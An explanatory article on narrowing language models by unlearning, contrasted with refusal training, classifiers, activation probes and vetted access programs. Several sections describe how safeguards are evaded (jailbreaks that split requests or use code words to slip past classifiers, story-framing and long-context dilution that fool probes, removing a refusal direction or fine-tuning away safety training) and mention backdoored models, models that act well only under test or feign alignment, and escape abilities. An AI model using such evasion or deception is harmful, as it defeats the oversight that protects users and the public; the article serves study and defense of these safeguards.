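# Narrowing AI models: removing abilities outside the intended use as a stage of safety training

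## What it means to narrow a model after pretraining

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train these models on so much text that a single one can write software, explain tax law and diagnose a sick houseplant. Most products need only a small part of that range. Narrowing, which some researchers call scoping, means deliberately reducing a trained model's abilities outside its intended use, so that a model sold for writing code is good at that but not at most unrelated tasks.

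Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built to write code and reason about it. Before releasing it, Meta checked what else it could do, partly by using the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the model scored 23.8% and human experts scored 22.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Meta released the model anyway, reasoning that comparable open models did as well or better. Some newer models score far higher than the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 52% for its model and 21.1% for humans.

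*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that coding assistants have a large amount of knowledge their users never use. Such surplus knowledge often causes only minor problems. In March 2026, someone got the customer-service agent of the restaurant chain Chipotle to answer programming questions, which *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (CX Foundation, 2026) treats as a minor embarrassment and a way to run up a computing bill. Virology knowledge, such as how to rescue a failing virus culture, is also unnecessary in a coding assistant, but it is a more serious concern.

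Narrowing would succeed for the coding model if it still wrote code as well as before but did no better on virology than a model that had never read any. Its virology performance would have to stay that low even when the user switched languages or tried a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety training). If the weights were public, it would also have to stay that low after a stranger trained the model further, which is much harder to achieve. Ideally, the same would be true of surplus abilities that nobody had thought to test.

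### Where narrowing would sit in training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several research models of 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens in a stage called annealing or midtraining, which uses a larger share of instructive and specialized text.

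The next stage, fine-tuning, continues the same kind of training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is any part of this process that the developer uses to prevent harmful behavior. Its most familiar form is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves it able to fulfil them.

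A narrowing stage would come after pretraining and before release, either before or after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model after narrowing it may bring back some of the removed abilities, while narrowing it after fine-tuning can damage what fine-tuning added, including refusals. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists such interference between safety measures among the unsolved problems. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) favors narrowing late for models that stay on the provider's own machines. Some providers let customers fine-tune such models, and a malicious customer could use that service to add hazardous knowledge, so the provider would remove the knowledge after the customer's fine-tuning, just before putting the model into use.

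### Having an ability, showing it, being willing to use it

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability, that the test failed to bring the ability out, or that the model declined to use it. When Meta compared Code World Model with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b in several cases gave general advice on solving the challenge but did not take the steps. Meta calls these "soft refusals" and suspects that they lowered the score. The standing instructions placed before a question can also affect results. Meta dropped them for Code World Model's text-only biology tests because the model seemed to do better without them.

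Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show its full ability, and it has no natural end point. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it left out attacks in which the user retrains the model. Its scores are therefore a lower bound on what someone could get from the weights. Li and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to see whether these contained the right answer even when the output was wrong.

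"Willing" here means how often a model complies when someone asks. Meta calls this kind of behavior propensity, as opposed to capability. Refusal training changes willingness but not ability. The same is true of scoping, the method in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to answer requests that belong to its job and refuse all others. Scoping might well have kept Chipotle's agent on topic, but it isn't narrowing, because the programming ability is still there for anyone who gets past the refusal.

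A model's abilities include facts, skills and tendencies. A fact is a piece of information, such as which mutations made a given flu strain spread through the air. A skill is being able to do something, such as find the bug in a program, and knowing facts is not enough to have one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, give an example from GPT-3, an early large model, which could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3. A tendency is a habit of behavior, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Narrowing targets facts and skills, and is often unsuitable for tendencies, because a model that should never manipulate anyone still has to recognize manipulation.

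### Saying what should go

Developers can specify the target in two ways. In passive narrowing, they collect examples of what the model should be able to do (a whitelist) and allow it to lose any other ability. Active narrowing uses a blacklist of abilities to remove and is meant to preserve the rest. For Code World Model, the passive version would keep programming and the language and reasoning it needs, but would allow the model to lose its knowledge of virology, Roman history and soup recipes. The active version would target only virology.

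Passive narrowing could, in principle, remove dangers nobody has thought of, whereas an active method needs someone to name the danger first. Researchers call tasks and inputs within the range a deployment is meant to handle in-distribution, and those outside it off-distribution. A passive method is supposed to preserve the model's performance on in-distribution tasks and inputs and ruin it on off-distribution ones. The developer has to describe the intended use well, because a wanted ability missing from the examples may also be lost.

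Active narrowing usually means unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or skills. Unlearning uses a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. When Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology, their forget set was research papers and their retain set was Wikipedia text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used clearer cases in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one, the forget set is Korean text and the retain set is English text. In another, the model is supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

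### Suppression and removal

If a narrowed model fails every virology question, the ability to answer them may be gone, or it may still be in the weights, with a small amount of later training keeping it out of the output. The second case is suppression. An ability has been removed when recovering it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time.

To tell whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed, researchers use a relearning attack: they fine-tune the narrowed model on a little data from the forget set and measure how fast the ability returns. Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and count the most successful run, because a real attacker would also try more than once. They want a model that does well on the retained tasks and still does badly on the forgotten ones after the best attack.

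How fast a narrowed model relearns an ability is usually judged against a model filtered from scratch, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle is trained on the same data as the original model with the unwanted material taken out, so it never had the ability. In the Korean example, the original was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on the English alone. Researchers then train both the narrowed model and the oracle on the same Korean data, and divide the amount of training the narrowed model needs to reach a given score by the amount the oracle needs. A ratio near 1 indicates that the ability was removed, a ratio near 0 indicates that it was suppressed, and ratios in between indicate degrees of removal.

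The oracle is an imperfect standard. It requires pretraining a second model, which few can afford at commercial scale, and it isn't guaranteed to lack the unwanted knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image model trained without any pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him, because models generalize from related material.

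Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "removal" and "suppression". For Bogen and colleagues, removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data, most simply by retraining without it, and suppression means keeping certain content out of a model's outputs, for example with a filter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classifies methods as removal-intended or suppression-intended, based on their designers' aims. For someone about to release a model, the outcome matters, not the aim. If an afternoon of fine-tuning restores the model's virology ability, the method only suppressed it, even if it was designed to remove it.

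### Unlearning for privacy and unlearning for safety

Unlearning began as an answer to a legal problem. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a record from a database easily enough, but a model trained on that record may still carry traces of it, and retraining the model after every request would be ruinously expensive. So researchers looked for cheaper ways to reach the model that retraining would have produced. (Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute how far Article 17 applies to trained models at all.)

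In this older version, the actual training data is split into a forget set and a retain set, and the goal is a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. One test is a membership inference attack, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Removal for safety targets an ability, so the forget set is a sample that represents a whole domain and need not contain anything the model was trained on. Removal for privacy targets the influence of particular training data, and a developer can achieve either goal without the other. A developer who perfectly erases the influence of one virology paper has met the privacy standard, but the model may be as good at virology as before because it learned the same technique from ten other papers. A model could also lose the technique but retain a statistical trace of the paper, which would be a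 privacy failure but would not matter for biosecurity.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy a more promising use than safety, since it deals with specific, identifiable pieces of data. For safety, they worry that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge it kept. How much this matters must depend on the ability. The problem is more obvious for a chain of reasoning in chemistry than for an obscure laboratory trick that one cannot work out from a textbook.

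### Two benchmarks

Much of the research on unlearning for safety relies on the same two tests. One of them, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), measures the knowledge that should be removed. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each has four possible answers. Li and colleagues' preprint had 4,157 questions, and the version published at a machine-learning conference, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668. The test is a proxy because a public exam on building weapons would itself help people build them. The academics and consultants who wrote the questions instead asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or is a component of it. One biology question concerns the difficulties of building a genetic system for large viruses. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help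 an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, is used to check that wanted abilities have survived. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions, which cover 57 subjects, from freely available sources such as practice exams. It suits active narrowing, where the model should keep nearly all its abilities, though some loss may be intended even there, because the subjects include virology and computer security. It can be the wrong check for passive narrowing. A coding model that has lost its knowledge of law and history will do badly on MMLU, as its developer intended, so the check should measure its coding ability instead.

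Guessing scores 25% on both tests, so a model that knows none of the answers should score about 25%, not zero. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing one answer in five, and a fall from 65% to 45% means that half of the knowledge no longer shows in the score. A score far below 25% is a bad sign, because a model is unlikely to miss that consistently without some information about which answers are right.

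### The methods and the positions

Besides unlearning, several other techniques might narrow a model, though most were devised for other purposes. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. If the training data covers only the wanted tasks, the student may never learn the others. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts of a network, ideally those that contribute least to the wanted tasks, and developers usually then train the model further to recover lost performance. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and its arithmetic less precise. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer searches for the change to the model's internal activations that best brings out unwanted behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite it.

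People disagree about whether developers should use any of these for safety. Some favor removing surplus abilities after pretraining. Others would keep the abilities and control their use through refusal training, monitoring and access rules. A third approach is to keep the model from learning them during pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do by filtering the unwanted material out of the training text. Developers can combine these approaches. Li and colleagues, for example, suggest giving the public an unlearned model and keeping the unrestricted one for approved users, such as virologists.

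## The case for removing abilities a deployment does not need

The case for removal is that a model cannot misuse an ability it doesn't have, or help anyone else misuse it. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, MIT AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that advanced AI systems in high-stakes settings should "know what they need to know for the intended application and nothing more." Casper adds that many systems need a broad range of abilities, so this is not an argument for very narrow AI. But an image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

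### From shallow training to unforeseen failures

Casper begins by arguing that fine-tuning puts little pressure on knowledge from pretraining that never shows in the model's output, because it rewards or corrects only that output. He compares fine-tuning to learning "a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms" and cites several studies of models' inner workings in support.

The hidden abilities can then resurface. By late 2023 researchers had used a jailbreak to get bomb-making instructions out of GPT-4, and others had undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on as few as ten examples. Even harmless examples sometimes had this effect. The standard fix is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that bring out the bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. Casper calls this a band-aid, because the model may learn to handle those particular inputs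 without learning to behave well in general. In one experiment Casper cites, the same method of attack worked again on a model after adversarial training. In another, adversarial training failed to remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave).

Casper argues for narrowing mainly because developers cannot train against failures they don't know about. Teaching a model to refuse the harmful requests they have thought of does nothing about a backdoor nobody has found, a model that behaves well only while it seems to be under test, or a kind of misuse nobody has invented yet. But these failures can do damage only if the model has the relevant abilities. A customer-service model that knows no biology cannot help anyone grow a pathogen, even if someone has hidden a trigger in it. Removing whole areas of ability would therefore limit the harm from failures nobody anticipated.

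### The wider case for narrow tools

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may also be easier to understand from the inside, and that it may be easier to verify that they have a given property. More speculatively, they suggest that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so people might be less likely to lose control of AI if they relied on many narrow tools instead of a few general agents.

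*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed a version of this idea before large language models became prominent. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can become as capable as any general agent. In this scheme, developers build broad capabilities by combining focused ones, and they limit what a service can do by restricting the information and resources it receives.

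Drexler's proposal often fits poorly with Casper's because it limits what a system does more than what it knows. Drexler holds that a bounded task doesn't require bounded knowledge. Machine translation, for example, can improve with extensive knowledge of the world. On this view, a translation service that knew virology would be acceptable as long as it only translated. Casper would presumably reply that a jailbreak can get a language model to do things outside its task. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reliably enforce a task limit without also removing the underlying knowledge. Drexler also concedes that AI services could empower bad actors, which bounding each task doesn't prevent.

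### Which abilities to remove

Thomas Kwa, commenting on Casper's post, suggested that developers might eventually remove nearly every ability they can without unacceptable damage to the rest. Kwa would start with abilities whose removal would "let us bound the potential damage" from a very capable system. Besides knowledge of specific subjects, these might include the system's ability to improve itself, escape, or modify itself in ways that change its ultimate goals. Kwa left open which of these abilities will matter and which are feasible to remove.

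Barez and colleagues also suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as who built it and how its training works. A model with bad goals could use that knowledge to exploit the known biases of the people who score its answers, or to feign good behavior so that its developer doesn't change it. Removing the knowledge might prevent such behavior. It could also help diagnose it, if the model acted differently afterward.

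These targets are harder to isolate than virology. A model that escaped from its server would probably use programming and system administration, which customers want from a coding agent, though a translation model could do without them. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, similarly thought that dangerous facts are easier to separate out than dangerous skills. Hardly any model needs the blueprint of an atomic bomb, and a developer could leave such facts out and let authorized users look them up. But culturing a pathogen takes the same skill whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon.

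### Casper's list of methods

Casper lists three families of passive methods. The most direct is to train a model from scratch on only approved data. The second draws on continual learning, which tries to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. Casper suggests reversing some of its techniques to speed up forgetting. The third is compression, such as distilling or pruning a model only for the target tasks. Casper noted in 2023 that nobody had systematically studied compression as a way to deliberately narrow language models.

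Methods for active narrowing include meta-learning, which here means training a model to do its intended task well but to be very bad at adapting to another chosen task. If this works, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on that other task makes little progress. Researchers can also use interpretability tools, which trace how a network produces its output, to find the parts responsible for an ability and then change them (edits) or disable them (lesions).

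Latent adversarial training can serve either purpose. The developer looks for disturbances to the model's activations that make it fail at its intended task (the passive version) or bring out a specific bad behavior (the active version). Casper proposes disturbing the activations because the exact phrase that sets off a backdoor may be nearly impossible to guess, while the internal state it produces may be much easier to find. Casper also mentions simpler methods, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training and so acts as a mild form of unlearning.

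### Eight requirements

Casper sets eight requirements for a good narrowing method and illustrates them with a model that should be useless to a bioterrorist.

| Requirement | What it would mean for this model |
|---|---|
| It works in ordinary use | The model fails a test of knowledge about making new pathogens |
| It works in unusual circumstances | It also fails when the test is in a language with little text online |
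| It withstands jailbreaks | No trick prompt gets it to explain how to make a bioweapon |
| It withstands fine-tuning | It still fails after a little training on dual-use biology |
| It withstands learning from the prompt | It cannot help an attacker who shows it related research papers |
| It leaves no knowledge inside | A probe of its activations cannot tell whether a described weapons procedure would work |
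| It beats simple alternatives | It is safer than an ordinary model told to pretend it knows nothing useful for bioterrorism |
| It avoids side effects | It is still a helpful assistant and can pass a high-school biology exam |

Refusal training can meet the first requirement and might also meet the next two. The requirements about fine-tuning and internal knowledge best distinguish removal from suppression. Casper expects the comparison with a simple instruction to be easy to pass.

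Casper proposed testing for the side effects of unlearning with a set of textbooks and matching exams. Researchers would make a model unlearn one textbook at a time and then give it every exam. They would repeat this with different ways of trying to recover the lost knowledge. If the unlearning method worked well, the model would fail only the exam that matches the unlearned textbook. If a method meant to remove biotechnology also removed mathematics and physics, the model would fail those exams too.

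### Dangers nobody listed

All the examples in the table concern bioweapons, which developers already list as a danger. It is harder to show that narrowing protects against unlisted dangers. Passive narrowing does so only if models lose abilities that training stops rewarding. By Casper's own account they mostly don't, because large pretrained models are very resistant to forgetting. Fine-tuning a model only on code would probably leave much of its virology knowledge in place. The argument therefore requires that methods beyond ordinary fine-tuning, such as distillation or latent adversarial training, broadly damage abilities outside the whitelist.

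A developer can't directly test whether narrowing has removed dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to test many abilities that played no part in the design of the method. If a method meant to keep only programming has removed chess, Korean and contract law, it has probably removed many other abilities too, though it may have missed a dangerous one.

Some unforeseen failures don't require abilities beyond those the deployment needs. A coding model with a backdoor could insert a security hole into a customer's program using only the programming skill it was sold for. Narrowing limits the kinds of harm such a model can do, but leaves it just as dangerous within its intended use.

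Active narrowing needs a list of what to remove, but it still offers some protection against misuses nobody foresaw. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology cannot help with any misuse of it, so a list of broad subjects covers more than a list of forbidden requests.

Writing the list is hard, though. Barez and colleagues compare it to designing rewards for reinforcement learning, where developers often have to revise a reward after a system finds an unexpected way to exploit it. They expect developers to revise their unlearning targets similarly when people discover new forms of a harmful ability. Each round of unlearning tends to damage the model's other abilities somewhat, and the next round starts from the damaged model, so the losses add up.

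A commenter called aog shared Barez and colleagues' worry that a model could build dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge, such as by learning to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that removing the dangerous knowledge that comes from particular documents might still help, because the model might then have to reach the dangerous conclusion by reasoning in writing, where a monitor could catch it. That would benefit a company that runs the model itself, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without a monitor.

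### How Casper's view has moved

In January 2025, Barez and many coauthors, including Casper, concluded that unlearning can be only one component of a safety framework and recommended looking for other ways to control capabilities. Casper contributed technical feedback and copyediting, so the paper is weak evidence of Casper's personal view. Later that year, Casper helped lead the work of O'Brien and colleagues on filtering pretraining data.

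In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published in November 2025, Casper said that research on post-training methods for making models resist tampering, including Casper's own work, "hasn't been going so well." The best techniques withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Filtering the training data had improved resistance about tenfold. Casper was still "really excited" about the progress that post-training methods might soon make.

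*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who propose a defense often say it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other people attack the same kinds of defense, the best last for around several hundred training steps, and methods that do better tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. The paper suggests there may be "fundamental limitations" on how deeply any post-training method can remove some kinds of knowledge. Even resistance to thousands of steps might not deter anyone, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Gathering suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody yet knows how big.

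Casper has also become more concerned about what a narrowed model can look up. The 2023 post said it was probably fine for such a model to retrieve facts from a document, as long as it couldn't do anything new with them. Casper and colleagues now treat retrieval as an unsolved problem, because a model without knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. They suspect that such a model would be worse at finding the right material than a model with that knowledge, just as human novices are worse at it than experts, but they know of no direct test in large models.

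Casper still wants safeguards that reach deep into the model, as the title of an April 2026 talk, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep*, suggests. The talk focuses on models with public weights. Casper and colleagues suggest running post-training methods for much longer, starting them during pretraining, or training against a wider range of attacks. The main change is that Casper now expects removal to work best in the training data. This weakens the argument about unforeseen failures. The 2023 post described a hypothetical model trained only on approved material, whereas the filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested removes material on one known danger, so it needs a list of what to remove, just as active unlearning does.

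*Position* (2026) argues that controlling what models can do should be a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. It proposes combining controls on the training data, on the model's weights and internal representations, and on the deployed system, because each kind fails in a different way when used alone. How much post-training removal can add depends on who has the weights. Casper's discouraging figures are for attackers who can retrain the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's coding assistant cannot do that, so a method that fails for a model with public weights might still be worth using there.

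## The case for keeping abilities and controlling their use

Companies that run their models on their own machines mostly leave dangerous abilities in and control who can use them. They train the model to refuse some requests, add separate programs that check prompts and answers, and give approved professionals wider access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the same cybersecurity skills serve attackers and defenders, so the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

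### What removal would cost

A defender often has to write an attack that exploits a server flaw to find out whether the flaw matters. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A model that had lost the ability to attack software could not have helped with this. Similarly, a doctor treating a poisoning has to know what the poison does, and a virology lecturer has to explain how viruses spread.

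A developer could serve such people with a second, unrestricted model, as Li and colleagues suggest, but it is simpler to run one model for everyone and vary the rules. A provider can also change rules quickly, closing an account or tightening a filter the same day it discovers a new kind of misuse. Removing another ability, or putting one back, takes more training and a new round of tests, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

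A commenter on Casper's post raised a different objection, that a model with no knowledge of harmful things cannot protect itself from people who want to exploit it. The evidence was slight, since it came from one small, older model that learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than another. The commenter credited the harmful text in the first model's training data, but the two models also differed in other ways.

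*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before answering a technical question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. GPT-5 noted that the answer could help someone build an explosive device, and withheld the numbers. A model that knew nothing about explosives would have missed the danger, but it would also have had no numbers to give. Missing knowledge is a bigger problem when a model can do harm without it. For example, an agent that cannot recognize a weapons protocol might translate one, or fetch it from a database and pass it on.

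### Refusal training and safe completions

In refusal training, the developer decides which requests the model should decline, trains it on examples of good answers and refusals, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward the right choice. The model's decision comes to depend more on the request than on what the answer would contain. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of the fireworks question that requested the same information. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

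OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *s* measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and *h* measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that points the user to safety standards and licensed experts might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most helpful answer that stays within the policy.

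Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to the malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse.

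GPT-5 improved on o3 by more, with a share of safe answers 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, GPT-5 was much safer than o3, while the two versions that differed only in safety training were equally safe, so much of GPT-5's advantage there probably came from something other than the change in safety training. Graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts in the top two of four harm levels, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The main set of prompts came from everyday use of ChatGPT, so these tests don't show how well the method withstands a determined attacker.

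### Classifiers around the model

Providers therefore add classifiers, separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes one that checks prompts and another that checks answers as the main model produces them. To train them, Anthropic writes a constitution, which describes forbidden and permitted content, and uses a language model to generate examples of both. It can cover a new threat by amending the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model. But the constitution, like a blacklist, covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

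Some attackers got past this pair of classifiers by hiding a request in pieces inside harmless text. Others had the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a response to these attacks, an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the prompt. The researchers invited people to look for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Participants found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 queries against the old system and two in about 226,000 against the new one, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing.

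Anthropic reduced the computing needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a stronger classifier. The system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk attack. That is the lowest discovery rate of any version, but a second discovery would have pushed it above the exchange classifier's rate. The results are therefore better evidence of the large saving in computing than of stronger protection against attacks.

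No participant found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in that much detail. However, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and much effort.

Attacks that get past classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

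### Probes inside the model

Anthropic's first check for signs of harmful use is a probe, the kind of small classifier that Li and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge. The probe uses activations that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results to give a score for each token, and averages the scores over the whole text. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the provider can block the request or send it for a closer check.

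Probes that average over a whole text can fail when the text is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they placed a harmful request in a very long stretch of harmless code, it barely changed the average, and a simple probe missed 99% of such attacks. Their preferred probe, which takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, missed 3%, though they had trained it only on shorter texts. Overall, its accuracy was close to that of Gemini models told to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

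Deliberately disguised requests got past these probes much more often. When another Gemini model rewrote attack requests as parts of a story, the preferred probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Cybersecurity is especially hard to monitor because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's. The probe also flagged about 7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

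Newer probes can monitor an AI agent through a long session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one for Reflection AI's Beam model. It keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, and its training data has a separate label for each request or action, so a refusal isn't labelled harmful just because the request was. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. It then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to check the text caught 72.7%. By replaying recorded attacks on Beam, they estimated that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers in a replay can't adapt, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a live test.

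A 5% false-alarm rate is high if nearly all users are honest. If one security session in 100 were malicious, the monitor would flag about five honest sessions for every malicious one. A provider that blocked every flagged session would lose customers, so it needs another way to tell honest users from malicious ones.

Probes may also work less well on a narrowed model. They depend on the model's activations differing between harmful and harmless requests, and a model that has lost its knowledge of cyberattacks might no longer represent the difference clearly.

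### Access for vetted professionals

OpenAI controls access by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's access program for them, Daybreak, now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer restrictions for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specifically for security research, including writing attacks.

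OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of the same model, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on this test therefore came from the model's own training. This weakens the argument that one model can serve everyone, because OpenAI could switch off its filters for approved users but had to train a second model to remove most refusals.

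Applicants have to verify their identity, accept limits on how they use the models, and allow monitoring. From September 2026, OpenAI also required hardware security keys for individual accounts, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Only organizations can normally apply for Red. According to OpenAI's help page, approved users still have to turn on reduced refusals for a request in its coding app, and they may not pass access on to their customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorization.

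Monitoring requires the provider to see what users are doing. OpenAI therefore warned that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform.

Other companies have similar programs. Shao reports that Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block, and that Google's Fairwind offers them Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions. How well vetting works is hard to judge. OpenAI's announcement of the two tiers gives completion rates but not how often approved users misuse their access, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that reduced safeguards bring extra risk.

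### When someone else has the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without classifiers, monitoring or identity checks, so its trained refusals are the only safeguard left, and they are easy to remove. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction, or pattern of values, in the model's activations. Anyone able to alter the weights could suppress that pattern with little damage to the model's other abilities. Qi and colleagues found in the same year that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the answer doesn't open with a refusal, little in the model's training stops it from continuing.

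Supporters of controlled access can reply that refusals were never meant to be the only safeguard. Kramár and colleagues also think that training a model to refuse is not robust enough, so they add monitoring. On this view, a company should keep its most dangerous models on its own machines, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber, and protect the weights from theft. This is a good reply for a company that sells access to a model, but it doesn't help one that wants to publish the weights, since publishing them gives up every control except the refusals.

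Removing the ability, the obvious alternative for a published model, may not last, because the post-training defenses that Casper and colleagues surveyed hold up poorly against hostile fine-tuning. Controlled access also helps less once an equally capable model is free to download, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, while a defender who wants OpenAI's model still has to apply.

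## The case for acting during pretraining instead

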